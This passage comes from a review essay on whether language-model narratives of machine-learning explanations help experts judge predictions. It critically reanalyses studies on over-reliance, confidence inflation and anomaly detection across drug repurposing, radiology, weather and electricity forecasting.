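Each link is a recorded relation that a pharmacologist can look up. Heart failure also causes fluid retention and has links to both genes, and amyl nitrite targets *NPR1*. Huang and colleagues add that *NPR1* helps the body excrete water, so increasing its activity could offset the fault. That last step is an interpretation, because the chain records that the drug targets the gene but not that the effect would be large enough, or in the right direction, to help a patient. Rewriting the chain as "amyl nitrite restores water balance through *NPR1*" would hide that this step is an interpretation.

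A chain can also keep an expert from dismissing a surprising prediction too soon. TxGNN ranked zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome, which looks like a mistake because zolpidem is a sedative and the syndrome can leave parts of the brain underactive. The explanation pointed to the drug's action on a gene linked to autism, and Huang and colleagues then found reports that zolpidem sometimes temporarily rouses people with severe brain injuries. This evidence is partly anecdotal, so the prediction may still be wrong. With eight million relations to draw on, TxGNN could probably also produce chains that make many wrong predictions seem worth considering.

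### What a study of twelve experts can show

Huang and colleagues tested the chains with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher. They also took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Several said the chains helped them examine a drug's molecular targets and think about possible side effects.

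The clinical researchers are among the participants in this literature who most resemble domain scientists, and the result is encouraging. But the reported gain of 46% could come from better judgement, from more willingness to accept predictions, or from both, because the accuracy figure combines right and wrong predictions, and 12 of the 16 predictions were right. Suppose that participants without explanations had accepted predictions at random half the time. They would have judged 8 of the 16 correctly on average. If explanations had led them to accept every prediction, they would have judged 12 correctly, a 50% improvement, even though they could not tell right predictions from wrong ones.

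Four wrong predictions are too few to settle this. Twelve people each judged all four, giving 48 judgements. If half came with explanations, each condition had 24, and an acceptance rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The difference between the two conditions would have a standard error of about 14 points, so even a 25-point rise in the acceptance of wrong predictions could be due to chance. The accuracy gain was only just significant ($p = 0.044$).

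A pilot like this can show whether experts understand a display, what they use it for and whether it slows them down. It could also detect a very large effect on accuracy. It cannot establish that the chains help experts calibrate their trust better, and Huang and colleagues call for a larger study. The explanations were also diagrams, so the study doesn't show whether the same chains would work better or worse in prose.

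### What experts ask for

Two further studies gave experts attributions without a narrative and help show what a narrative would need to add. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with Korea's weather service on a neural network that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. Forecasters wanted to know how well the model did in different kinds of weather, why it made a prediction, and how confident it was in each place, so the researchers built a panel for each question.

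Four forecasters then compared a version that showed only the predictions with two that added explanations. They trusted the versions with explanations more. But they found the "why" panel, a heat map of the parts of the radar image that influenced the prediction, hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use it at work. They also doubted they would use the confidence panel, even though forecasters had asked for one, because they often have to decide quickly. The researchers collected only ratings, so we don't know whether the explanations would have improved anyone's forecasts.

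In one case, a narrative might have made the heat map more misleading. The map highlighted the edge of the radar's range, most likely because a storm was arriving from beyond it. A language model could easily have described that edge as a place where the storm was forming.

The same technique produced a more useful finding, that the model's predictions for a location depended on average on radar data from within about 150 kilometres. Weather moving at 60 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so predictions further ahead may be guesses. The model's accuracy on heavy rain fell steeply, from 0.60 at one hour to 0.13 at six hours on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasters who read about this limit would know when to doubt the model, but they wouldn't learn about it from an explanation of any single prediction.

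Clinicians had a similar wish in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023). The study tested a tool that recommends whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. Of its 23 participants, 20 wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was, which the tool did not show.

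In a study by Wysocki and colleagues, participants judged five invented patients with the tool's score alone, then five others with the score, a plot of past patients and a bar chart of SHAP values. Their trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. The researchers report that explanations reduced uncritical acceptance of the tool in some respects but also strengthened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The tool was wrong about only one patient in each half of the study, so any difference in how often people followed bad advice could be due to the patient rather than the explanation.

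Explaining such charts in words seems to change the ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), adding text from a language model to explanation charts raised trust by 0.26 points on a five-point scale among 128 end-users. The study did not measure whether the text improved their decisions.

### What could reconcile the gains with the harms?

The X-ray study found that text made people worse at catching errors, while the radiology trial and the TxGNN pilot reported higher accuracy. These results can all be true, in part because a persuasive explanation can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions. A chest imaging study by Taehee Lee and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, found this pattern. According to RT Medical, a company that wrote about the study, ten readers interpreted images from 100 patients, first alone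 and then with one of two language models. The better model was right 76% of the time. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, higher-quality reasoning from the language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its incorrect ones.

As in the earlier example of the chemist's 100 predictions, this trade-off raises accuracy only if the model is right often enough. In the X-ray study, 30% of suggestions were wrong, so a gain of 3.1 points on the right ones would cancel the loss of 7.3 points on the wrong ones.

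The studies also differ in how much they can show about wrong predictions.

| Experiment and condition | Different wrong predictions per reader | Judgements of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues, text alone | 6 | 510 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step | 4 | 92 |
| Huang and colleagues, with and without chains | 4 | 48 |
| Wysocki and colleagues, with SHAP values | 1 | 23 |

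Most of the evidence on over-reliance among trained readers comes from the study that found harm, and the two studies that found gains in accuracy had few chances to detect over-reliance. This is a reason to give more weight to the X-ray result, though it comes from readers who were not specialists.

Expertise probably also matters. In the *Radiology* study, more expert readers accepted fewer incorrect suggestions, and expertise protected them more than confidence did. That comparison depends on only ten readers, but it fits the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, in which experienced radiologists followed wrong step-by-step advice less than a third of the time. Explanations can also help experts less. Kayser and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues in which highlighting improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not experts in the task.

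The studies also differed in what readers could check. The radiologists had the scans and the patient's history, and each step of the reasoning referred to something in them. In the X-ray study, highlighting may have helped by showing readers where to look in the image to compare it with the text. Readers can also look up each link in a TxGNN chain separately. No experiment directly varied what readers could check, so any effect of this difference remains a guess.

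If the guess is right, a narrative written from SHAP values alone is less likely to help a chemist judge a prediction. She can't look at her molecule and see whether the aromatic rings lowered the prediction by 0.9. She can check that the narrative matches the table and judge whether the chemistry sounds reasonable, but neither shows her the molecule's actual solubility. She can, however, compare the prediction with the measured solubility of related compounds. Her expertise would help most there. For instance, she might notice that the closest compounds in the data lack the flat ring system that makes hers likely to crystallise tightly. With a molecule unlike any she has worked on, she may be more like the medical students than the radiologists.

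## Why can a narrative raise confidence without improving judgement?

Once the chemist has the SHAP values and the model's typical error, a narrative written from them gives her little new evidence about whether the prediction of −3.8 is right, and so little reason to feel surer of it. Lukassen and colleagues tested what a narrative adds for a reader who already has the numbers.

The five experiments used forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative for each of 60 weeks, based on the SHAP values and the forecasting model's average errors. The same two language models then played the readers in place of people, with instructions to answer as someone with a limited background in machine learning. These simulated readers made 2,730 judgements in total and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

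### Four experiments without a clear gain

In the first experiment, the simulated readers estimated a forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges, such as "medium" for 5% to 15%. The second experiment repeated this task with an extra control. In the third, they predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its three most influential inputs changed. In the fourth, they studied five earlier weeks and their outcomes, with or without narratives, then estimated the error for a new week that had no narrative.

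| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Correct if always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) | 48.3% |
| Estimate the error, repeated | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.25 (0.69 to 2.27) | 48.3% |
| Predict the effect of a change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) | 46.7% |
| Learn from five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) | 45.5% |

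An odds ratio above 1 means that correct answers were more likely with narratives. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. In the third experiment, for example, the narratives could have slightly reduced the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. Lukassen and colleagues also checked whether the effects were small enough to ignore. Their criterion was a 95% probability that the odds ratio was between 0.84 and 1.20, but this probability never exceeded 35% in the four experiments. Sixty weeks of data were therefore too few to detect a modest benefit, so the results don't show that narratives are useless.

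The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows that the simulated readers would have done better in all three tests of error estimation by answering "medium" every time. The inputs to a forecast may contain too little information about its likely error for any narrative to help readers estimate it.

The third experiment is a fairer test, because the correct answer depends only on how the forecasting model works. Readers did score higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, and their confidence tracked their accuracy somewhat more closely with narratives. With narratives, they were right 24% of the time when they rated their confidence at 3 and 71% of the time when they rated it at 5. Without narratives, the figures were 41% and 56%. One test of this difference was significant and another was not, so this is only weak evidence that narratives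 helped.

### How much confidence did the text add?

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence, and that the presence of text, rather than its content, causes this. Their data support both claims only weakly.

In the first experiment, average confidence was 3.33 when readers saw only the forecast and its inputs. It rose to 3.81 when they also saw the SHAP values and the model's average errors, and to 3.92 when the researchers added the narrative, though the last increase was not significant. Confidence in wrong answers also rose, from 3.46 to 3.83 to 3.90. Most of this increase therefore came from the numbers, and a SHAP table without any prose could have the same effect on a chemist.

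The second experiment added a placebo narrative, written for a different week. Because this narrative explained the wrong forecast, any confidence it produced could not have come from a correct account of the case.

| | No narrative | Right week's narrative | Another week's narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1's confidence | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
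| GPT-4o's confidence | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

The right narrative raised confidence significantly this time (p = 0.002). The wrong one raised it about two-thirds as much on average, a borderline effect (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). The pattern differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 became much more confident with the right narrative and only slightly more with the wrong one, which suggests that its confidence depended on the narrative's content. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with the right narrative and rose a little with the wrong one.

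The changes are also small in practical terms. With the right narrative, 224 of the 240 ratings were 4. Most of the increase in average confidence came from a drop in the share of 3s, from 19% to 6%. It is unclear what this shift means in a language model, or whether a person would show it.

The placebo, a narrative from another week, probably also reassured readers about the forecast's reliability. The writer had instructions to explain how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast, and every narrative used the same average errors. One published example ends with the claim that the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction" within about 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast for that week was off by 33. The readers may therefore have responded to a specific claim about reliability rather than to the mere presence of text.

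If narratives raised confidence, the effect did not carry over to a week without one. In the fourth experiment, where narratives accompanied only the earlier weeks, average confidence in the new week was 3.57 whether or not those narratives had been shown.

### A faithful narrative of corrupted data

Only the fifth experiment produced a significant effect on accuracy, and that effect was harmful. The forecasting model relies heavily on consumption in the previous seven weeks, and the researchers replaced those figures with implausible ones. They set the most recent week to about 51 kilowatt-hours for a cold-season forecast, a fifth below the lowest week in the data, and to about 328 for a warm-season forecast, a fifth above the highest. They then reran the forecasting model and SHAP, and had the language models write new narratives.

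A model forecasting a household's electricity use for January receives very low recent consumption values and produces a low forecast. The SHAP values correctly attribute much of the drop to those recent weeks. A narrative based on them might then state that the household has used little electricity lately, so the model predicts that low use will continue. This is faithful to the model and sounds like common sense. But the household used more electricity than the input values show, and a heated house near Paris is unlikely to use so little in January. The narrative also includes the model's average error, which does not apply here because researchers measured it on normal data.

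The same thing could happen to the chemist if someone entered her molecule's weight as 31 instead of 310. She could then read in a faithful narrative that the molecule's low weight raises its predicted solubility, because small molecules tend to dissolve well. She would probably notice the error if she saw the number 31, which is about the weight of methanol, but she could easily miss it if she saw only the words "low weight".

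The simulated readers saw the original and corrupted weeks, always with the inputs, SHAP values and average errors. They labelled each forecast reliable or unreliable. The last two rows of the table show the results of the signal-detection formulas for DeepSeek-R1's answers, with "reliable" counted as acceptance.

| | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weeks labelled unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |
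| Original weeks labelled unreliable | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted weeks labelled unreliable by DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 29% |
| Corrupted weeks labelled unreliable by GPT-4o | 5% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity $d'$, DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Criterion $c$, DeepSeek-R1 | −0.58 | −1.19 |

Detection of corrupted weeks fell by half. GPT-4o hardly ever noticed them even without a narrative, so nearly all the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1.

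Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narratives made anomalous inputs sound normal. However, the readers also labelled fewer of the original weeks unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's ability to distinguish original from corrupted weeks fell only slightly, by much less than the margin of error, while its tendency to answer "reliable" rose a lot. The significant result does not establish that the narratives explained away anomalies, because a general lean towards "reliable" would by itself improve accuracy on original weeks and reduce it on corrupted ones.

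This tendency would look like an improvement in a test with mostly original weeks. The narratives raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on original weeks and lowered it by 15 points on corrupted ones. If fewer than about 18% of weeks were corrupted, readers with narratives would give more correct answers overall, even though they would miss half of the warnings they would otherwise have caught.

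Readers also had high confidence when they missed problems. On corrupted weeks, their confidence averaged about 3.95 when they wrongly answered "reliable" and about 3.5 when they caught the problem. The gap was about the same without narratives, so the narratives did not cause it.

The researchers expected the language models to write better explanations. Both can draw on the fact that people use more electricity in winter, and either could have pointed out that the recent figures made no sense. It is unclear why neither did. The prompt was to explain why the forecasting model had produced the forecast, not to assess whether its inputs were believable, which may have narrowed what they wrote.

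The experiment used one kind of corruption, in which the recorded inputs were false but actual consumption was unchanged. The problem is different when a molecule's inputs are correct but the training data contained nothing like it. The readers were also language models that received the narrative immediately before the question, and a person might spend more time on the figures themselves. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text may sway people more easily than it swayed their simulated readers, but they did not test this.

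### People who felt they understood more

Truss and colleagues supply the human data for the comparison, although they measured only what people reported. Each of their 128 online participants looked at seven charts explaining a model's output, such as a ranking of factors in credit risk or a heat map of a faulty circuit board. Participants saw every chart in two rounds, once with text from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and once without, and half of them got the text first. They then rated their agreement with one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction.

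On five-point scales, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in understanding was largest for the circuit-board heat map (0.53 points) and a dense plot of SHAP values from a factory (0.41), which participants had found hardest to understand without the text. We would expect this if the text helped people read difficult charts. People who rarely used explanation tools also gained more than regular users.

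The evidence on trust is less solid than the headline result suggests. In the first round, when each participant had seen only one version, perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, and that difference was not significant. This comparison is too imprecise to rule out a true effect of 0.26 points. Alternatively, participants may have given higher trust ratings partly because they could compare the two versions and guess which was supposed to be better. Trust also fell for about a fifth of participants and stayed the same for nearly a quarter.

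The increase in trust closely followed the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues offer two explanations. The text may have helped people understand what the chart showed, or its logical tone may have created an illusion of understanding like the one proposed for chat users. The study can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the added trust was deserved, because it did not test participants' comprehension or their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

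### Explanations without content

Ellen Langer and colleagues proposed in 1978 that people often accept a reason without examining it when little is at stake. If the same is true of AI explanations, any text placed where readers expect an explanation could raise trust, even if it explains nothing.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US state pension. One group got no explanations during practice. A second got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third got useful ones, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then made further choices without help.

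| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI assistant. Satisfaction ratings therefore did not show which explanations worked. The study gives less support to the idea that any text will please people, since those who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who got none.

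An earlier experiment on chess puzzles had a similar result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the empty explanation for a recommended move was that it was the most advantageous, and the useful one was that it attacked the king and rook at once. People given useful explanations scored better on later puzzles than people given empty ones. Among the 96 people who completed the survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between useful, empty and no explanations.

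Neither experiment measured how confident people were that a particular prediction was right, which is what matters to the chemist. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites three studies closer to that question, and their results are mixed. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a food recommender as much as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that empty explanations made people agree with an AI classifier more often. But Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had provided them.

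The quality of the predictions may affect how closely people read the explanations. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) measured how far people moved their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. Explanations increased the shift, whether or not they were good. But people who worked with a poor AI were more sensitive to the quality of its explanations, perhaps because its mistakes gave them a reason to pay attention. A chemist who can't measure solubility for two weeks doesn't see the model's mistakes during that time, and so doesn't have that reason to pay attention.

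Trust depends on the kind of explanation as well as on whether there is one. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used loan approvals, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to having an explanation, while the trust of more expert users better matched the quality of the AI.

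### Fluency and length as cues

A second proposed cause is that people take good writing as a sign of a good prediction. Lukassen and colleagues draw on Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion, in which readers who don't examine an argument closely judge it by surface features. Fluency is often a reasonable cue with human experts, since someone who knows a subject well can usually explain it clearly. But language models can write equally well about right and wrong predictions, so their fluency is a poor sign that a prediction is right.

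The clearest evidence from human studies comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024), which reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People must also have taken in some of the content, because their confidence matched the model's accuracy better when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

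The reading times that Truss and colleagues recorded also fit the idea of a surface cue. The circuit-board heat map showed the largest gain in perceived understanding. The text beside it runs to about 200 words, which takes most people close to a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, compared with 16.0 seconds on the page without text. Many participants must have reported understanding more after reading only part of the explanation. The sight of a well-organised text may have impressed them, or they may have found the one sentence they needed, such as the one explaining the yellow areas.

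However, in an earlier run of the same study, with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o, participants spent almost twice as long on pages with text as on pages without. But their gains in understanding (0.43) and trust (0.30) were only slightly larger than in the later run.

Fluent prose does not always produce the most confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. They were less confident with the explanation, whether they were right or wrong. But their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 with either kind of help, so source passages also led to overconfidence. In the X-ray study, by contrast, doctors and students followed wrong advice more often with text than with a heat map.

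None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fluency. Longer explanations usually contain more claims, and a heat map differs from a paragraph in far more than style. A direct test would present the same facts in both polished and clumsy prose and compare how often readers accept wrong predictions.

### Making anomalies sound normal

Unlike the other two proposed causes, the third, rationalisation, depends on how the narrative explains an unusual case. A strange number in a table can act as a warning. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* cites a study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that went against people's expectations lowered their estimate of the model's accuracy. If a narrative gives a sensible reason for the strange number, readers may no longer treat it as a warning.

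The X-ray study offers some indirect support. Readers given only a text explanation were more likely to accept a wrong AI suggestion if the text accurately described signs relevant to the suggested finding. But those X-rays were not corrupted, and the readers could check the text against them.

If the harm comes from general reassurance, removing sentences like "you can reasonably trust the prediction" should help. The narrative would still mislead without them if the harm comes from rationalisation, in which it gives plausible reasons for implausible inputs. Researchers could separate the two by showing readers a corrupted week with a narrative written for an ordinary week. That narrative would contain the same reassurance but would not explain the strange figures, so if detection fell just as far, rationalisation could not be the main cause.

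## Which changes to a narrative make trust better calibrated?

To improve calibration, a change to a narrative has to give the chemist information that tends to differ between right and wrong predictions, or lead her to use such information if she already has it. In signal-detection terms, it has to raise $d'$. A change that affects all predictions alike only moves the criterion. For example, deleting a sentence such as "you can reasonably trust the prediction" would probably make her more cautious about every prediction, including the right ones.

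Researchers have tested several changes, but in other settings, mostly with language models that explain their own answers and with lay people or students as readers. Lukassen and colleagues point out that systems that write narratives from attributions have not yet adopted these changes. Among readers with medical training, the best-supported change is still adding a heat map to the text, which helped doctors and students reject wrong suggestions about X-rays.

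### Arguing both sides

A narrative could give reasons to doubt a prediction as well as reasons to accept it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Participants judged whether a language model, DeepSeek-R1, had correctly answered each of eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It had answered four correctly. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, which put them in a similar position to a chemist who can't yet measure her molecule.

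One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either an argument that the answer was right, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), or a summary of that trace. The $d'$ values below were calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| | Answer only | Argument for | For and against | Full trace | Summary of trace |
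|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 74% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54% | 58% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Correct judgements | 54% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Explanations rated helpful | | 83% | 72% | 57% | 64% |

People who read both sides accepted 57% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People also rated it most often as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different language model had written it afterwards.

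In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by $d'$, and the full trace did as well as the two-sided text. These results don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided text genuinely improved this ability. The two-sided text stands out only because it didn't make people readier to accept answers in general. The paper's own measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was also highest in the group without explanations, at 47%, compared with 44% for the one-sided argument and 41% for both sides. Palod and colleagues attribute the 47% to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

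Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The gap between 58% and 47% therefore has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and chance could explain it.

Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided text led people to accept 11 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also 6 fewer of every 100 right ones. If the gap between the two texts is real, the two-sided text produces more correct decisions only when the model is right less than about 64% of the time. With a more accurate model, the two-sided text is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

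The effect may also depend on what the reader knows. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, 64% of judgements were correct when they saw both sides and 47% when they saw only the answer. But among people who said they already knew the answer, 62% of judgements were correct when they saw both sides and 80% when they saw only the answer. There were probably few such cases, but they suggest that a manufactured objection can lead an expert to give up something she knows.

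An attribution can't supply the case against a prediction. The rings' −0.9 and the hydroxyl group's +0.6 can look like two sides of an argument, but neither is a reason to think that −3.8 is wrong. A two-sided narrative needs other evidence, as in this version with invented figures:

> The model predicts a log solubility of −3.8. It was off by only 0.3 on average for the five most similar molecules with measured solubilities, which supports this figure. But none of those five has this flat ring system, and the model has no feature for how tightly a molecule packs in its crystal. Tight packing would lower the true solubility.

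Without such evidence, a language model could still write an objection to any prediction. If its objections are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, they will make the chemist more hesitant but no better at telling which predictions are right. This is less of a problem for exam problems, because a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that someone can point out.

### Sources and contradictions

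Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of links to sources by asking 308 US adults eight yes-or-no trivia questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three clickable web sources.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
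|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Minutes spent when the answer was wrong | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so without sources participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as better calibration requires. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

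Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When people did click, they took about twice as long. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24% if they ignored the links. People chose when to click, so clicking may not explain all of that difference. Links also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when the model was wrong.

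These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could often find the answer. The chemist won't find hers in a paper on crystal packing, because it doesn't contain her molecule's solubility. The measured solubilities of closely related molecules are closer to the answer she needs, so a narrative should link to those first. She still may not act on them, since the NASA scientists who had detailed evidence links reported less trust but kept about as much of the draft.

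Contradictions in an explanation can also make readers doubt a wrong answer. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the trivia study contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful.

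Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. A system that edits narratives for smoothness risks hiding them instead. Keeping the numbers in the text helps readers catch some contradictions, since they can add the numbers up. A system could also point out where narratives from repeated SHAP runs disagree, but this would mainly warn the chemist that the explanation is unstable, and the prediction might still be right.

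### Probabilities instead of prose

A plain statement of the model's confidence might help a reader judge a prediction when a narrative doesn't. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and the result depended on the task. Their participants were university students with backgrounds in science and engineering. In one experiment, 80 of them answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-5, which answered six correctly. Each row of the table shows a separate group of 20 students.

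| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

"Corrected" means the participant rejected the model's wrong answer and found the right one. The language model's explanations improved both kinds of case, and the group that read them was the only one to beat the model's own 60% accuracy. This is among the best results for written explanations in this literature. The gain in accuracy was highly significant, but the evidence on corrections alone is a little less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, which may be a copying error.

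In the other task, 100 students, again 20 to a group, solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. The AI was again right on six out of ten. People who read a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The difference in corrections was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the two groups' predictions came from different AI models. In a smaller study, 27 students solved similar puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

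Cohen and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast. First, a logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them directly, whereas a description of shapes has to be translated back into a picture. Second, GPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability on the logic questions, so the probabilities couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. On the puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. A rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was much more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer, would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw those probabilities. The researchers calculated the rule's score afterwards from the same data, so it is an optimistic estimate.

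Ease of checking also seems to matter in other settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Logic questions meet that condition because everything needed to check the answer is on the page. The success of explanations on those questions may not carry over to narratives about molecules, because a solubility prediction does not meet the condition.

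For the chemist, the nearest equivalent to a probability is an error range for her own molecule. The typical error of 0.7 is the same for every prediction, so to know which predictions to doubt, she needs a range that is wider where the model tends to be further off.

### Stating the model's limitations

A general warning such as "this model can be wrong" has the same weakness as a typical error, because it appears beside both right and wrong predictions.

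Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more vivid disclosure with 418 people from a representative UK sample. Participants assessed 15 predictions of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, one of each, or no examples.

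The disclosure affected only the ratings of individual cases, and trust went up. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust in the predictions was about 73 in the group told of the limitation and 67 in the group that saw no examples. A check indicated that people had understood the disclosure, so they may have taken the developers' candour as a good sign. But the disclosure may not have caused the increase, because the group that received it had also seen two examples. The difference was small and not significant when that group was compared with people who saw the same kinds of example without the disclosure.

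It is also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six benchmarks of the system's performance, and the two groups differed in calibration on only three. Trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than anything they had read beforehand. Participants only gave ratings, so the study can't show whether the disclosure would have led them to reject more wrong predictions.

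Letting people discover a model's weaknesses can make them rely on it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used a debugging exercise to make people examine an AI system critically. The 234 participants relied on the system less afterwards, but not more appropriately. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier tests with language models. Marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but it often took more time and did not reliably make reliance more appropriate. Simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen worked better in those tests.

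A limitation is more useful to the chemist when it applies only to some molecules. If the narrative included the sentence "The model overestimates the solubility of molecules with three or more fused rings," she would have a reason to doubt the model's predictions for those molecules only.

### Asking for the reader's judgement first

The chemist could write down her own estimate before she sees the model's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but made the system less pleasant to use.

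Writing down an estimate before seeing the model's prediction plausibly helps calibrate trust. A chemist who has written −4.8 and then reads a prediction of −3.8 has to look for a reason for the difference. If she reads the prediction first, she can find a reason for it in the narrative before she has thought of an objection.

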